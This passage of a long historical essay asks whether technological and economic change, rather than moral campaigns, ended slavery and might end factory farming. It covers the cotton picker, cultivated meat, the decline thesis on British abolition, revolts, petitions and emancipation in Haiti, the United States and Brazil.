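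York also found that the prospect of a ban increased whaling for a time. According to The New Republic, owners had already invested in ships that would soon be useless, so they had a reason to catch as many whales as possible first. Soviet fleets illegally killed more than 25,000 humpbacks in two Antarctic seasons between 1959 and 1961, largely to meet the targets in their economic plans. This is hard to reconcile with West's first step, that people are lazy rather than evil, because Soviet officials ordered a great deal of work for products that were in little demand.

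### The mechanical cotton picker

In 1948, International Harvester began selling a machine that could replace people in the cotton harvest. It pulled the cotton from the plant with wet, barbed spindles. Heinicke and Grove (2008), in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, report that machines harvested 10 percent of the American crop by 1951 and 90 percent about sixteen years later. If freedom for enslaved cotton pickers had depended on this machine, most would have waited until the 1950s or 1960s.

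The mechanical cotton picker came too late to affect slavery, but it may have weakened the labor system that replaced slavery. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) describes an unwritten bargain in which workers gave planters loyal service in exchange for things that money couldn't easily buy. According to Alston and Ferrie (1999), the most important was protection from violence, which Black workers needed from planters because they lacked civil rights. The bargain saved planters money, since workers who depended on them needed less watching and were less likely to leave.

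A federal welfare programme would have given workers some of the same security without making them depend on a planter, so Southern planters used their power in Congress to keep such programmes out of the South. On this account, planters lost their reason to keep workers dependent once they had machines to pick the cotton in the 1950s, because they no longer needed so many workers. Southern congressmen then let welfare programmes expand.

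A reviewer for the Independent Institute disputes the timing, arguing that Southern members of Congress had stopped defending some parts of this system before the machine was widely used. The reviewer thinks the argument works better for the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency of the late 1930s that lent money to struggling tenants and often sought better contracts for them. Planters and their representatives increasingly protested against the agency as it grew.

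Gavin Wright thinks that labour scarcity led to the mechanical cotton picker, which makes the machine partly a result of workers' freedom. Federal laws of the 1930s had begun to break up the South's separate low-wage labour market, and during the Second World War workers left for better jobs elsewhere. Planters who were losing workers had a strong reason to buy machines. Before that, Southern politicians had kept schooling poor to make it harder for workers to leave, and the region had few engineers who could have adapted new technology to its crops.

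Cheap, captive labour can therefore delay the invention that would replace it. Heinicke and Grove found little sign that Southern customs slowed the picker's spread once factories were producing it. The south-eastern states started late, in about 1960, but then went from 10 to 90 percent adoption in nine years, faster than California and the rest of the West. Heinicke and Grove allow, however, that those customs may have weakened the incentive to invent the picker. West treats technology as progressing by itself and eventually reaching the victims, but cotton suggests that it may arrive later where coercion works well.

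Rain also slowed the machine's adoption, because weeds grew thickly in the humid South. Until the 1960s, planters still needed people to hoe them out before the harvest. As with the early tractor, mechanizing one task was of limited use while planters still needed the same workers for another.

### Factory farming and cultivated meat

Factory farming is the largest ongoing case, and so far technology has mostly increased what each farm can get from its animals. The synthetic vitamins and antibiotics that West described did this by making close confinement cheaper. Vitamin D in the feed replaced sunlight, and antibiotics reduced the risk of disease in crowded sheds.

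The savings come from spreading the cost of a building over more birds. A 10,000-square-foot shed holds 5,000 chickens at two square feet each. At the 67 square inches that West gives as the average, it holds about 21,500, and the building cost per bird falls by more than three-quarters. Before vitamins and antibiotics, many of the extra birds would have sickened or died, and the savings would have disappeared. These technologies met the physical needs that had limited farmers, but did not restore the birds' sunlight or space.

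Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks, could replace the animal entirely. Singapore approved the first sale in 2020 and the United States followed in 2023, but by the end of 2025 companies had sold only small amounts, mostly through a few restaurants, and it still cost far more than factory-farmed chicken. One product that went on sale in a Singapore shop in 2024 contained 3 percent cultivated chicken, and much of the rest was plant protein.

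Several governments banned cultivated meat before it could compete. Italy banned it in 2023, and Florida and Alabama did in 2024. Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Indiana and Texas followed in 2025, the last two for two years only. West had worried in 2017 that opponents of genetically modified crops might turn against cultivated meat out of a misguided attachment to nature. In Florida, though, the governor presented the ban as a defence of farmers and ranchers. Producers who profit from the existing method have a reason to ask for such laws, and they have more reason as the substitute gets cheaper.

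Cultivated meat would also have to replace more than one product. If it matched the price of minced beef but not of steak, milk or leather, cattle would lose some of their value, but farmers would still keep them. Conventional farms can cut their costs in the meantime.

West's weaker argument is that people will pay for kindness once it is cheap. The evidence from eggs is discouraging. Spending on eggs is roughly 0.1 percent of the world's income, and eggs from cage-free hens cost roughly 20 to 40 percent more to produce, so ending cages everywhere would cost about 0.02 to 0.04 percent of world income. Campaigners have tried to end cages for more than two decades and have won real changes in some countries, but most of the world's laying hens still live in them.

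### Buhler's objection

The core of Buhler's objection to West is that engines replaced farm horses for reasons unrelated to whether horses can suffer. Horses ate a great deal, tired quickly and pulled less than an engine. Even if slaves and farm animals had felt nothing, machines would still have done their jobs better. Buhler calls the past link between suffering and inefficiency a lucky coincidence, and sees no reason to expect it to extend to digital minds, which are conscious beings that run on computers and need no food or sleep.

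Another forum member, Vasco Grilo, answered that suffering does set a limit, because if conditions get bad enough, farmers will lose more to injury and death than they save. Buhler replied that the limit comes from the animals' physical needs, and Grilo agreed. The example of vitamin D supports Buhler's point, since chemists found a way to meet the animals' need for it without ending their suffering.

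Buhler's claim is less convincing for human slaves. People who felt nothing wouldn't have run away, rebelled or worked slowly on purpose, and owners would have saved the cost of drivers, patrols and dogs. Suffering reduced the profits of slavery because enslaved people could act on what they felt, though the losses were seldom large enough to end slavery. A digital mind that couldn't leave or slow down might suffer without costing its owner anything.

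West replied to Buhler in 2023 with the example of quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. West called it provably the most efficient method and was fairly confident that it doesn't involve suffering. An algorithm that suffered while it sorted would probably be slower, because the suffering would require extra computation.

Calling quicksort "provably the most efficient" is a little too strong. It needs about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order, while the theoretical minimum for any method that works by comparing items is about 8,500, and some other methods come closer to it. West's point doesn't depend on this, since none of those methods seems to need suffering either. The harder question is whether more complex programs do. West didn't claim to know, but would have been surprised if Buhler were more than 90 percent confident that they do.

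Buhler was willing to accept that suffering is a poor way to motivate an algorithm, but people might create suffering minds for other reasons. Buhler cited Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of extreme future suffering and has written about scientific experiments that need a subject with feelings. A reader of West's original essay had suggested another case in 2017. Someone who wants a realistic historical game might find it easiest to simulate conscious characters, some of whom would have terrible lives. An unconscious machine could not replace these victims, because their consciousness would be part of what the user wanted.

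West conceded in 2017 that the third step of the argument, that efficient solutions don't seem to involve suffering, gets weaker the more uses suffering has. By 2023, before the exchange about quicksort, West's views had changed most on this point. West now worried that suffering could be useful in itself, and suggested that the most efficient AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might be "one that's really sad about the lack of paperclips". Buhler didn't find that example very convincing, though it helped Buhler's side. West still thought that a few useful kinds of suffering wouldn't make the future bad overall, because most computation would have to involve suffering for that to happen.

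## Did economic decline bring about British abolition?

Even without new machines, a practice can lose its economic purpose if the market for its product collapses. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the historian Eric Williams, who argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain ended the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833 because its sugar colonies had lost their economic value. Historians call this the decline thesis. Williams was attacking an older account, in which a small group of Christian campaigners persuaded Parliament to put morality above the national interest.

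### Williams's argument

The argument, which Ryden (2001) retraces in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, runs roughly like this:

1. Slavery fed British industry. Ships took British goods to Africa, enslaved people to the Caribbean and sugar back to Britain, and merchants and planters invested some of the profits at home.
2. The sugar colonies declined after 1776. The early planters had the best soil and a protected market in Britain, but after 1763 they had to share that market with newly acquired islands such as Grenada. The American Revolution then cut off their usual food supplies, and 15,000 slaves died of famine in Jamaica between 1780 and 1787.
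3. Industrial interests turned against protected sugar. British manufacturers could now sell their goods all over the world, and saw less reason to pay more for sugar than people on the Continent did.
4. Abolition followed. Protection had encouraged planters to grow more sugar than they could sell at a profit, and Williams concluded that "overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition" and overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation.

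In this account, abolition came about because the people who had been supporting the sugar colonies through high prices stopped protecting them, whereas in West's mechanism slaveholders give up slavery themselves because something else pays better. Low profits still matter here because they left the planters with less influence and the country with less to lose from abolition.

Whether slavery financed British industrialisation is a separate question from why Britain gave slavery up. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) compares places within Britain using government records of who owned slaves in 1833. Prosperous places might simply have bought more slaves, so the study also used differences in the weather that slave traders met at sea. Bad weather slowed crossings, which killed more captives and drove some traders out of business, leaving less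 slave wealth in the places their families came from. Places whose traders had better weather had more slave wealth, more manufacturing and more cotton mills by the 1830s. Using an economic model, the study estimates that slavery wealth made Britain's national income 3.5 percent higher, equal to about a decade of growth at the time. That supports part of Williams's first step, though a decade of growth is far too little to explain the Industrial Revolution.

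### Drescher's trade figures

Seymour Drescher attacked the second step in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means economic suicide. Williams had judged the colonies' importance largely by their trade with Britain, so Drescher did the same. According to David Brion Davis, who reviewed the debate in The New York Review of Books, Drescher showed that this trade grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British trade did not begin its long decline until well after 1807.

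*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape 1999) gives figures for the eve of abolition, drawn partly from Drescher. The Caribbean colonies accounted for 21 percent of Britain's overseas trade in 1803–07, more than at any other time. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were still rising.

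Britain also had room to expand. It had recently taken Trinidad from Spain and Demerara from the Netherlands, and both had fertile, unplanted land but too few workers. Deaths outnumbered births among slaves in most of the Caribbean, so plantations there depended on new captives. Between 1807 and 1834 the enslaved population fell by 10.8 percent in Jamaica and by 25.3 percent in the new sugar colonies.

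Drescher therefore argued the reverse of Williams, that abolition caused the decline. Kaufmann and Pape report that British West Indian sugar output fell by nearly 25 percent in the thirty-five years after the ban on the slave trade, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. But those years include emancipation, so the ban can't explain the whole fall. Until 1834 the British colonies still exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil together.

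Trade and output figures can't fully answer Williams's argument, because they can also rise when planters overproduce. If planters ship 50 percent more sugar at a price 40 percent lower, their revenue falls by 10 percent.

### Ryden's sugar prices

Ryden argues that both sides misjudged the planters' income because they used London sugar prices. Those prices include the cost of shipping, which rose in wartime because ships sailed in slow convoys with more guns and larger crews. For example, if a hundredweight of sugar sells for 60 shillings in London and costs 10 to ship, the planter gets 50. If war raises the shipping cost to 20 and the London price to 65, he gets only 45. If inflation has also raised the price of everything he buys by a quarter, his 45 shillings buy what 36 used to.

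Ryden looked for prices in Jamaica instead. When an owner lived abroad, the law required the estate's manager to swear to a yearly account of the crop. In the parish of Westmoreland, many of these accounts recorded what buyers paid for sugar on the island. After adjusting for inflation, Ryden found that the price fell by 10.5 shillings, or more than 40 percent, between 1795 and 1807.

The starting date makes the fall look worse, because the revolution in Saint-Domingue had pushed prices up in the early 1790s. Prices had also been drifting down since 1750. Ryden accepts that this longer decline might only reflect cheaper production, since Jamaican planters were starting to use ploughs and better irrigation. But he argues that costs can't have fallen fast enough to offset a 40 percent drop in twelve years. Planters had hardly begun to use steam power, and a new variety of cane had disappointed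 them.

People at the time also thought the planters were in trouble. A parliamentary report of 1807 said their situation had been getting worse since 1799 because the price of sugar was falling. Davis thought *Econocide* had undercut a vital part of Williams's case, but complained in The New York Review of Books that neither Drescher nor his supporters had explained why so many contemporaries believed in the decline. He suggested that they may have been thinking of older colonies such as Barbados.

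Drescher and Ryden can both be right, because the colonies could have been producing and trading more than ever while planters earned less on each barrel of sugar. But lower sugar prices would not by themselves have made slaves not worth owning, since the price of a slave could fall too.

### Did the sugar crisis decide the vote of 1807?

In *West Indian slavery and British abolition, 1783-1807*, Ryden argues that the faltering sugar economy after 1799 gave abolition the extra support it needed to pass. But many MPs were evidently willing to end the slave trade during a boom. The House of Commons voted against the trade in 1792, when sugar prices were rising, though the House of Lords shelved the measure. Further bills failed narrowly in the Commons in 1795 and 1796, when prices were still high.

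Kaufmann and Pape blame the delay on the French Revolution, which made British conservatives afraid of any reform. By 1806 that fear had faded. Napoleon had brought slavery back in the French colonies, so opposing it now looked patriotic, and a government determined to pass abolition had taken office after the prime minister, William Pitt, died. Sugar prices were falling in the same years, so the date of the vote fits either a political or an economic explanation.

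The planters' behaviour is better evidence. If a ban on new slaves would cure overproduction, planters in the older islands should have welcomed it, because it would have kept workers from their new rivals in Trinidad and Demerara. In 1763, established planters had tried to limit competition in a similar way by lobbying Britain not to keep the French sugar islands of Guadeloupe and Martinique. But in 1807 the planters' lobby opposed the bill to abolish the slave trade.

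The sugar crisis may still have helped bring about abolition. An MP who already disliked the slave trade had less to lose by voting against it when sugar was doing badly. This is West's weaker argument, that people act on moral concern once doing so requires less sacrifice. Ryden's evidence supports it better than it supports Williams's claim that overproduction "demanded" abolition.

### What had changed by 1833

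Williams seems to have a stronger case for 1833, because by then the planters had far less power in Parliament. Kaufmann and Pape cite estimates that the planters had 35 to 56 firm supporters in the Commons in the mid-1820s and only 12 to 19 in 1833. Historians still disagree about how badly the plantations were doing, and J. R. Ward has argued that slavery remained profitable into the 1830s.

But Parliament had helped to cause the decline. After cutting off new captives from Africa, the government restricted the movement of slaves from the crowded older islands to the fertile new colonies. According to Davis's review in The New York Review of Books, this raised costs and stopped British planters from benefiting from a growing world market. Slavery in the British colonies was less competitive in 1833 partly because campaigners had won a ban on the slave trade in 1807, so its weakness can't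 be a wholly separate explanation for emancipation.

The electoral reform of 1832 fits both accounts. Williams saw the new Parliament as representing the manufacturers of Lancashire instead of the planters. The reform also gave the vote to many Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England). Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate and generally opposed slavery on religious grounds.

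The sugar duties help to separate economic motives for abolition from moral ones. Manufacturers who wanted cheap sugar didn't need emancipation, because Parliament could have let in foreign sugar on equal terms. Instead, it kept the protective duties for more than a decade after the emancipation act. Kaufmann and Pape put the cost to British consumers at £5 million to £5.5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. The Whig government fell after it tried to cut the duties in 1841. Most abolitionists had opposed the cut, although many of them favoured free trade, because slaves would have grown the cheaper sugar.

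Some industrialists were also slave owners. Heblich and colleagues found that eight of the fifteen founders of the company behind the Great Western Cotton Works in Bristol appear in the records of compensation to slave owners.

### The £20 million

That compensation came to £20 million, or about £25 for each of the roughly 800,000 people freed. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts it at about 5 percent of Britain's GDP at the time. According to Kaufmann and Pape, officials expected to have to raise all taxes by 4 percent for ten years to pay for it, which comes to about 40 percent of one year's tax revenue. The government spent roughly what it raised, so this was also about 40 percent of a year's spending. The government borrowed the money and made the last payments on the debt in 2015.

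Britain paid slave owners £25 for each enslaved person, which counts against the strongest version of the decline thesis, since it is unlikely to have paid that much for worthless property. But the payment wasn't purely a sacrifice for a moral cause. Most abolitionists opposed compensation because they denied that anyone could rightfully own a person. The upper-class members who still dominated Parliament were unwilling to set a precedent for taking property without payment. The people who had been enslaved got no money and had to work for their former owners for several more years.

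Economic decline may also have helped by making emancipation cheaper. If the colonies had kept importing slaves and expanding, there would have been more people to free and richer owners to satisfy.

### Measuring sixty years of costs

Kaufmann and Pape tried to put a figure on everything Britain gave up between 1808 and 1867, by which time the Atlantic slave trade had all but ended. They added what the government spent to the business that Britain lost by withdrawing from slavery while its rivals continued. They expressed each loss as a yearly average share of national income:

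| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade, including supplies sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

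They give the total as 1.78 percent and in one place call it "nearly 2 percent", but the items add up to 1.95 percent. For comparison, they calculate that rich countries' untied development aid, which recipients can spend where they like, averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease.

The government's own spending is the most reliable part of the total. The £20 million was about 5 percent of one year's income, or 0.08 percent a year when spread over sixty years, which is close to the figure in the table. Davis's review in The New York Review of Books gives the cost of suppressing the foreign slave trade as some £12 million, or about 0.05 percent a year. These two items make up only about 7 percent of the total.

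Lost trade accounts for about three-quarters of the total cost. Kaufmann and Pape do not show how they calculated those figures, so it is unclear whether they counted lost sales or lost income, which can be very different. If a Manchester firm lost a West African order for £1,000 of cloth but could sell the same cloth elsewhere for £950, Britain would be £50 poorer, not £1,000. If the true loss was only a fifth of the lost trade in the table, the total cost falls to about 0.8 percent of national income, which is still more than three times what rich countries later gave in untied aid.

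The lost trade also depends on how far the British colonies would have expanded with sixty more years of slave imports, which nobody can know. Some of the other costs were partly transfers between British subjects. Taxpayers paid the £20 million to slave owners, many of whom lived in Britain, and part of what consumers overpaid for sugar went to British planters.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. David Eltis argued that an open slave trade would have reduced labour costs on plantations throughout the Americas, so British consumers would probably have paid less for coffee and cotton goods as well as sugar, but the table includes only sugar. The true cost might be half of Kaufmann and Pape's figure or might exceed it, but it is hard to see how it could be close to zero.

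### Was Britain serving its own interests?

French and American observers suspected that Britain had selfish reasons for its campaign. Britain may have wanted to deny slaves to rival colonies after giving up the slave trade itself. Some evidence for this comes from 1806, when Parliament first banned the trade to colonies that Britain had captured from France and would probably have to give back. Supporters presented the bill as a way to avoid strengthening an enemy. When an opponent accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of disguising abolition as national interest, he replied that if this were so he would be "glad indeed, not of the disguise, but of the abolition".

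The economic explanation is weaker for Britain's later campaign against the slave trade. By the late 1830s, when British pressure became intense, Cuba and Brazil were the only large importers left. Cutting off their supply of slaves would mainly have raised the price of sugar and coffee, which most people in Britain bought. West Indian planters did support the patrols in order to hurt their competitors, but by then they had almost no political influence.

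Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, gives more weight to strategy. Victory at Trafalgar had removed the threat of invasion, and war with France had made Britain a de facto ally of Haiti. Parliament also knew that the US Congress was likely to end slave imports in 1808, and didn't want the Americans to get the moral credit. These are plausible reasons for acting in 1807, but they hardly explain sixty years of patrols. And Parliament could gain moral credit only if other people already thought the slave trade was wrong.

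The navy gained little from its patrols against the slave trade. Its West African bases were thousands of miles from the important sea routes, and as late as 1849–50 senior admirals complained that the patrols took ships they needed elsewhere. Searches of foreign ships contributed to a war scare with the United States in 1841 and damaged relations with France. Trade with Africa in other goods didn't grow as some abolitionists had promised.

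Parliament didn't retreat when abolition cost more than expected. Abolitionists had wrongly predicted that other countries would soon follow and that free workers would grow sugar as cheaply as slaves, and nobody in 1807 agreed to give up almost 2 percent of national income for sixty years. Yet the navy went from keeping fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835 to about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. At the peak, according to Marginal Revolution, more than 14 percent of the whole fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. Research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, summarised in the same post, found that when members of Parliament tried to end the patrols, ideology was the main factor behind votes to keep them.

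Eltis pointed out that a government concerned only with national income would have stationed the same ships off Texas to protect an illegal slave trade from Cuba to the American South, where planters grew the cotton for British mills.

Self-interest did matter inside Parliament. In the general elections from 1835 to 1857, the gap between the two main parties was 4 to 16 percent of the vote, so either could lose power if the Dissenters turned against it. Ministers had a selfish reason to continue the campaign, but only because so many voters wanted to end the slave trade and accepted their share of the cost. Voters' willingness to pay had limits. In 1846, when cheap sugar also had mass support, Parliament voted to phase out the protective duties, and Britain began buying more slave-grown sugar.

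## How revolt, mass campaigns and war ended slavery

### Saint-Domingue and the French reversal

Slavery in Saint-Domingue showed no sign of economic decline in 1791. The French colony, now Haiti, held about half a million slaves and grew more sugar and coffee than any other colony in the world. That August, slaves on the northern plain revolted and burned the cane fields and mills. The owners still had legal title to the slaves but could no longer force them to work, which was what had made the title valuable.

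France then granted legal freedom because it needed soldiers. By 1793 it was at war with Britain and Spain, which both wanted Saint-Domingue, and Spain was recruiting the rebels. The French commissioners in the colony had too few troops to win without Black soldiers, so they offered freedom in return for support. The government in Paris extended emancipation to all French colonies in February 1794. No mass campaign in France had demanded it, and defenders of slavery had prevailed in the first revolutionary assembly.

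Napoleon reversed France's abolition of slavery in 1802. In Guadeloupe his troops defeated the Black soldiers who resisted, and tens of thousands of people who had been free for eight years were enslaved again. In Saint-Domingue, many Black officers had defected to the army Napoleon sent, but they turned against it when they learned what had happened in Guadeloupe. Yellow fever killed much of the French force, the survivors surrendered in late 1803, and Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

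Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue had the same ruler and the same main crop, and the same law had freed their slaves. Slavery ended for good in Saint-Domingue because former slaves had an army that could beat Napoleon's, which was badly weakened by disease. In Guadeloupe, slavery was restored and lasted until 1848. A difference in profitability can't explain these outcomes, since Napoleon wanted slavery back in both places.

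Owners recovered some of their losses even in Haiti. In 1825 France sent warships and made Haiti promise to pay 150 million francs, mainly to compensate former owners, in return for recognition of its independence. A revolution in Paris in 1848 gave French abolitionists the chance to end slavery. Victor Schoelcher issued the emancipation decree before the newly elected assembly could meet, because he feared that the deputies would delay freedom until they had agreed on what to pay the owners.

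### The Jamaican rising

Just after Christmas 1831, slaves set fire to the Kensington estate, on a hill in north-western Jamaica, as a signal to their neighbours. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist preacher, had planned a strike for wages, but it turned into a rebellion. Taylor (2020), in *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33*, puts the number of rebels at 60,000. They mostly attacked buildings and machinery. Rebels killed fewer than twenty white people in total in this rising and the two other large ones in British colonies after 1815, in Barbados and Demerara. Soldiers put down all three, and the authorities in Jamaica executed Sharpe and some three hundred others.

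A failed revolt can still make slaves less valuable to their owners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slave brings in £4 a year above upkeep. At 8 percent interest, that income is worth £50 if it continues indefinitely. After a revolt, the owner has to pay another £1 a year in tax for soldiers and sees a 4 percent chance each year of losing the slave. Adding that risk to the interest rate means discounting the remaining £3 at 12 percent, which makes the slave worth £25. Parliament paid an average of about £25 for each person it freed. An owner who would have refused that offer before the revolt might accept it afterwards.

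In *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, Leon-Ablan (2024) looked for this effect in the records of Jamaica's assembly. Slave prices dropped suddenly after a rising in the winter of 1823–24 and kept falling. Military spending rose sharply during the larger rising of 1831–32. The price evidence is fairly thin, because it comes from sales by bankrupt estates and stops before the larger rising. British abolitionists had also relaunched their campaign in 1823, so buyers may have been worried about political action in London as well as revolts.

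Leon-Ablan then tested whether revolts changed votes in Parliament. For each of 192 English and Welsh boroughs, Leon-Ablan counted the residents who owned slaves in colonies that had a rising of at least 1,000 people between 1823 and 1832. Boroughs with more of these owners were more likely to have an MP who sided with the abolitionists in 1833. By this estimate, the revolts moved 37 to 43 boroughs, about a fifth of the total, to the abolitionist side. The result holds when the count includes only owners with slaves in the four Jamaican parishes where the rising took place, so it doesn't simply reflect differences between Jamaica and other colonies.

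But owning slaves in St Vincent, which had no large rising in these years, predicted abolitionist votes at least as strongly as owning them in Jamaica, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The abolition bill also passed its second reading without a recorded vote, and the study relies on seven other votes, about compensation and the former slaves' further term of service, all of which the abolitionists lost. An owner who hoped for a generous payment had little reason to want his MP to vote with the abolitionists on compensation. The revolts may well have changed owners' minds, but these votes can't show that the act would have failed without the revolts.

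Some defenders of slavery changed position. The Marquis of Chandos, who chaired the planters' lobby, declared himself an abolitionist in early 1833 and later claimed compensation for 379 slaves.

The rising also made slavery harder to defend in Britain. Taylor argues that it made ministers fear losing the Caribbean to civil war unless they freed the slaves. White Jamaicans blamed the missionaries, and mobs destroyed Baptist and Methodist chapels. Planters were now attacking the churches of the same British public they had been asking to pay for the troops who protected them. The missionary William Knibb then toured Britain and told Protestant congregations whose members had votes what had happened.

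Revolt had the opposite effect in Virginia. In August 1831 Nat Turner led a rebellion there that killed about 55 white people. The state legislature debated gradual emancipation that winter, rejected it, and passed harsher laws against Black preachers and religious meetings. Slaveholders had great power in that legislature, whereas the Parliament in London that abolished slavery in Jamaica answered to people who mostly owned no slaves.

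### Petitions and the sugar boycott

British abolitionists had been building public support since 1787, mainly through petitions, which let people without a vote address Parliament. Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, links the movement's beginnings to the American Revolution.

| Year | Main demand | Petitions | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | End the British slave trade | About 100, more than half of all petitions that year | Some 60,000 |
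| 1792 | End the British slave trade | 519 | About 400,000 |
| 1814 | Stop France reopening its slave trade | 1,370 | A fifth to a third of those eligible to sign |
| 1833 | End slavery in the colonies | More than 5,000 | Over a million |

In 1792 petitions for abolition outnumbered those against it by a hundred to one. Only men signed the early petitions, but in 1833 more than 180,000 women signed a single petition.

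The sugar boycott let women and children join the campaign sooner. In a 1791 pamphlet, William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could spare one African from slavery or death by giving up sugar for 21 months. That is about 455 pounds for each person spared. Thomas Clarkson, who travelled the country organising the campaign, estimated that 300,000 people had stopped using slave-grown sugar. He was not a neutral observer, but even his figure was only about 3 percent of the population.

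The sugar boycott probably cost planters little, because the revolt in Saint-Domingue had cut the world's sugar supply and prices rose despite the boycott. The boycott's main effect was probably to recruit people to the abolition movement. Families that argued about sugar at home were more likely to attend meetings, and politicians found it harder to ignore a movement with hundreds of thousands of members.

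The petitions had mixed results. Those of 1792 helped win a vote in the Commons, but the slave trade continued for another fifteen years. The petitions of 1814 worked faster. The foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, had agreed to let France resume its slave trade for five years, and the public reaction convinced him that British foreign policy had to include suppressing the trade. But many signers couldn't vote, and many MPs had no need to please them.

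### What the Reform Act changed

Before 1832, a landowner or a few dozen voters could choose the MP in some boroughs, and West Indian planters had used such seats to get into Parliament. The Reform Act took away all 111 seats held by 56 of these boroughs, and one seat each from 30 more. According to The Victorian Web, 44 of the seats went to 22 larger towns, including Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and Sheffield.

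The number of people who voted in England and Wales also rose from 74,638 in 1831 to 390,700 in 1832, according to figures from the University of Warwick. This overstates how much the franchise grew, because nobody voted in the many seats that were uncontested in 1831.

Abolitionists prepared for the new electorate. In 1831 George Stephen and others founded the Agency Committee, which demanded immediate emancipation and asked candidates to pledge their support. According to Taylor, hundreds did, and the Commons that met in 1833 was the first with a majority for abolishing slavery. Ten years earlier, William Wilberforce had counted only "a few sturdy Abolitionists" there.

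The pledges seem to have increased support for abolition, but they don't account for all of it. In Leon-Ablan's data, 60 percent of MPs who had pledged sided with the abolitionists in at least one of the seven votes of 1833, compared with 26 percent of those who hadn't. Some candidates who pledged would have supported abolition without being asked, so the pledges caused less than the full gap. MPs who hadn't pledged still made up 64 of the 110 who voted with the abolitionists, because there were far more of them.

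The effects of the Reform Act and the rising are hard to separate. Soldiers put down the rebels in January 1832, the act became law that June, and the election began in December. Each probably made the other more effective. King's Collections' *Emancipation* gives weight to both and to public opinion, and adds that ministers had Haiti in mind when they negotiated the terms. Once abolition had a majority, planters could no longer preserve slavery by resisting in Parliament, so they bargained over compensation.

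### War in the United States

American slavery ended when it was highly profitable and slave prices were near their peak. In 1858 Abraham Lincoln said he didn't suppose that slavery could end peacefully in less than a hundred years. One reason was that the Constitution gave Congress no power over slavery inside the states, and an amendment needed the approval of three-quarters of them. If the fifteen slave states had voted together, they could have blocked an amendment until there were 45 free states in a union of 60.

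The slaveholders gave up that protection by seceding. Lincoln had won the 1860 election on a promise to keep slavery out of the western territories, which did not threaten it in the existing slave states. In March 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred Congress from ever interfering with slavery in the states. By then seven states had seceded, partly because they expected new free states to leave them permanently outnumbered. Four more joined them after the fighting began.

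Slavery now helped the South fight. Slaves grew the Confederacy's food and dug its fortifications, which allowed a larger share of white men to serve as soldiers. In May 1861 three slaves escaped to Fort Monroe, a Union base in Virginia. The Union general there, Benjamin Butler, refused to return them because their owner had been using them to build a Confederate gun battery. Congress backed this policy with a law in August, and in 1862 it declared that slaves who escaped from rebel owners to Union lines were free.

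Roughly half a million slaves escaped to Union lines or came under Union control during the Civil War. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, most of them former slaves. Recruiting field hands strengthened the Union army and deprived the Confederacy of workers, so emancipation made military sense even to northerners who cared little about slaves.

Most of the four million were still in slavery when the Confederate armies surrendered in 1865. The Thirteenth Amendment needed ratification by 27 of the 36 states, and eight of the 27 that ratified it were former Confederate states whose new governments depended on the Union's victory. Congress had paid owners in the District of Columbia up to $300 for each person freed in 1862, but almost no other slaveholders got any compensation. Slavery was efficient by the owners' own measure when an army ended it. Its profitability helps explain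 why ending it took a war, since owners had so much to lose.

### Flight, politics and immigrants in Brazil

In 1870 slavery was still highly profitable in Brazil, and planters showed no sign of giving it up, according to *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)*. Yet in 1888 parliament abolished it without a civil war or compensating the owners.

Brazil's domestic slave trade had weakened political support for slavery. After the slave trade from Africa stopped in the early 1850s, coffee planters in the centre-south bought slaves from the rest of the country, at first 5,000 to 6,000 a year and later about 10,000. By the end of the 1870s, slaves made up less than a tenth of the population in more than half of the provinces. Northern owners had sold slaves at a good price, and many no longer had much reason to defend slavery.

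In December 1880 and January 1881, the three main coffee provinces, Rio de Janeiro, Minas Gerais and São Paulo, imposed heavy taxes on slaves brought in from elsewhere. They feared that whole regions were becoming free territory where runaways could hide and abolitionists could organise. When the abolitionist Joaquim Nabuco tried to get a bill debated in 1880, only 18 deputies supported him, 14 of them from the north and north-east. The north-eastern province of Ceará did become free territory when it banned slavery in 1884.

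In the late 1880s, slaves in Brazil fled the plantations in growing numbers. Soldiers helped hunt them only reluctantly, and in 1887 a group of army officers asked the government to stop using them for this work. Meanwhile, the province of São Paulo was paying to bring in Europeans. Immigration to the province rose from 6,500 people in 1885 to 32,000 in 1887 and 90,000 in 1888. Planters who expected their slaves to leave could now replace them, and in the first months of 1888 planters in the province freed around 100,000 people.

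Seyler and Silve (2022), in *The end of slavery in Brazil*, tried to separate these influences by studying thirteen parliamentary votes from 1884 to 1888 across 122 districts. A rise of four percentage points in the immigrant share of a district's population made its deputy 14 points more likely to vote for emancipation. They also mapped *quilombos*, settlements that runaway slaves founded in remote or rugged country. In districts with many slaves, an extra 20 square kilometres of quilombo land made a vote for emancipation 6 points more likely. In an earlier summary, *Investigating the Political Economy of Slavery Abolition in Brazil*, they estimated that the effect of escape was between a fifth and a half of the effect of immigration.

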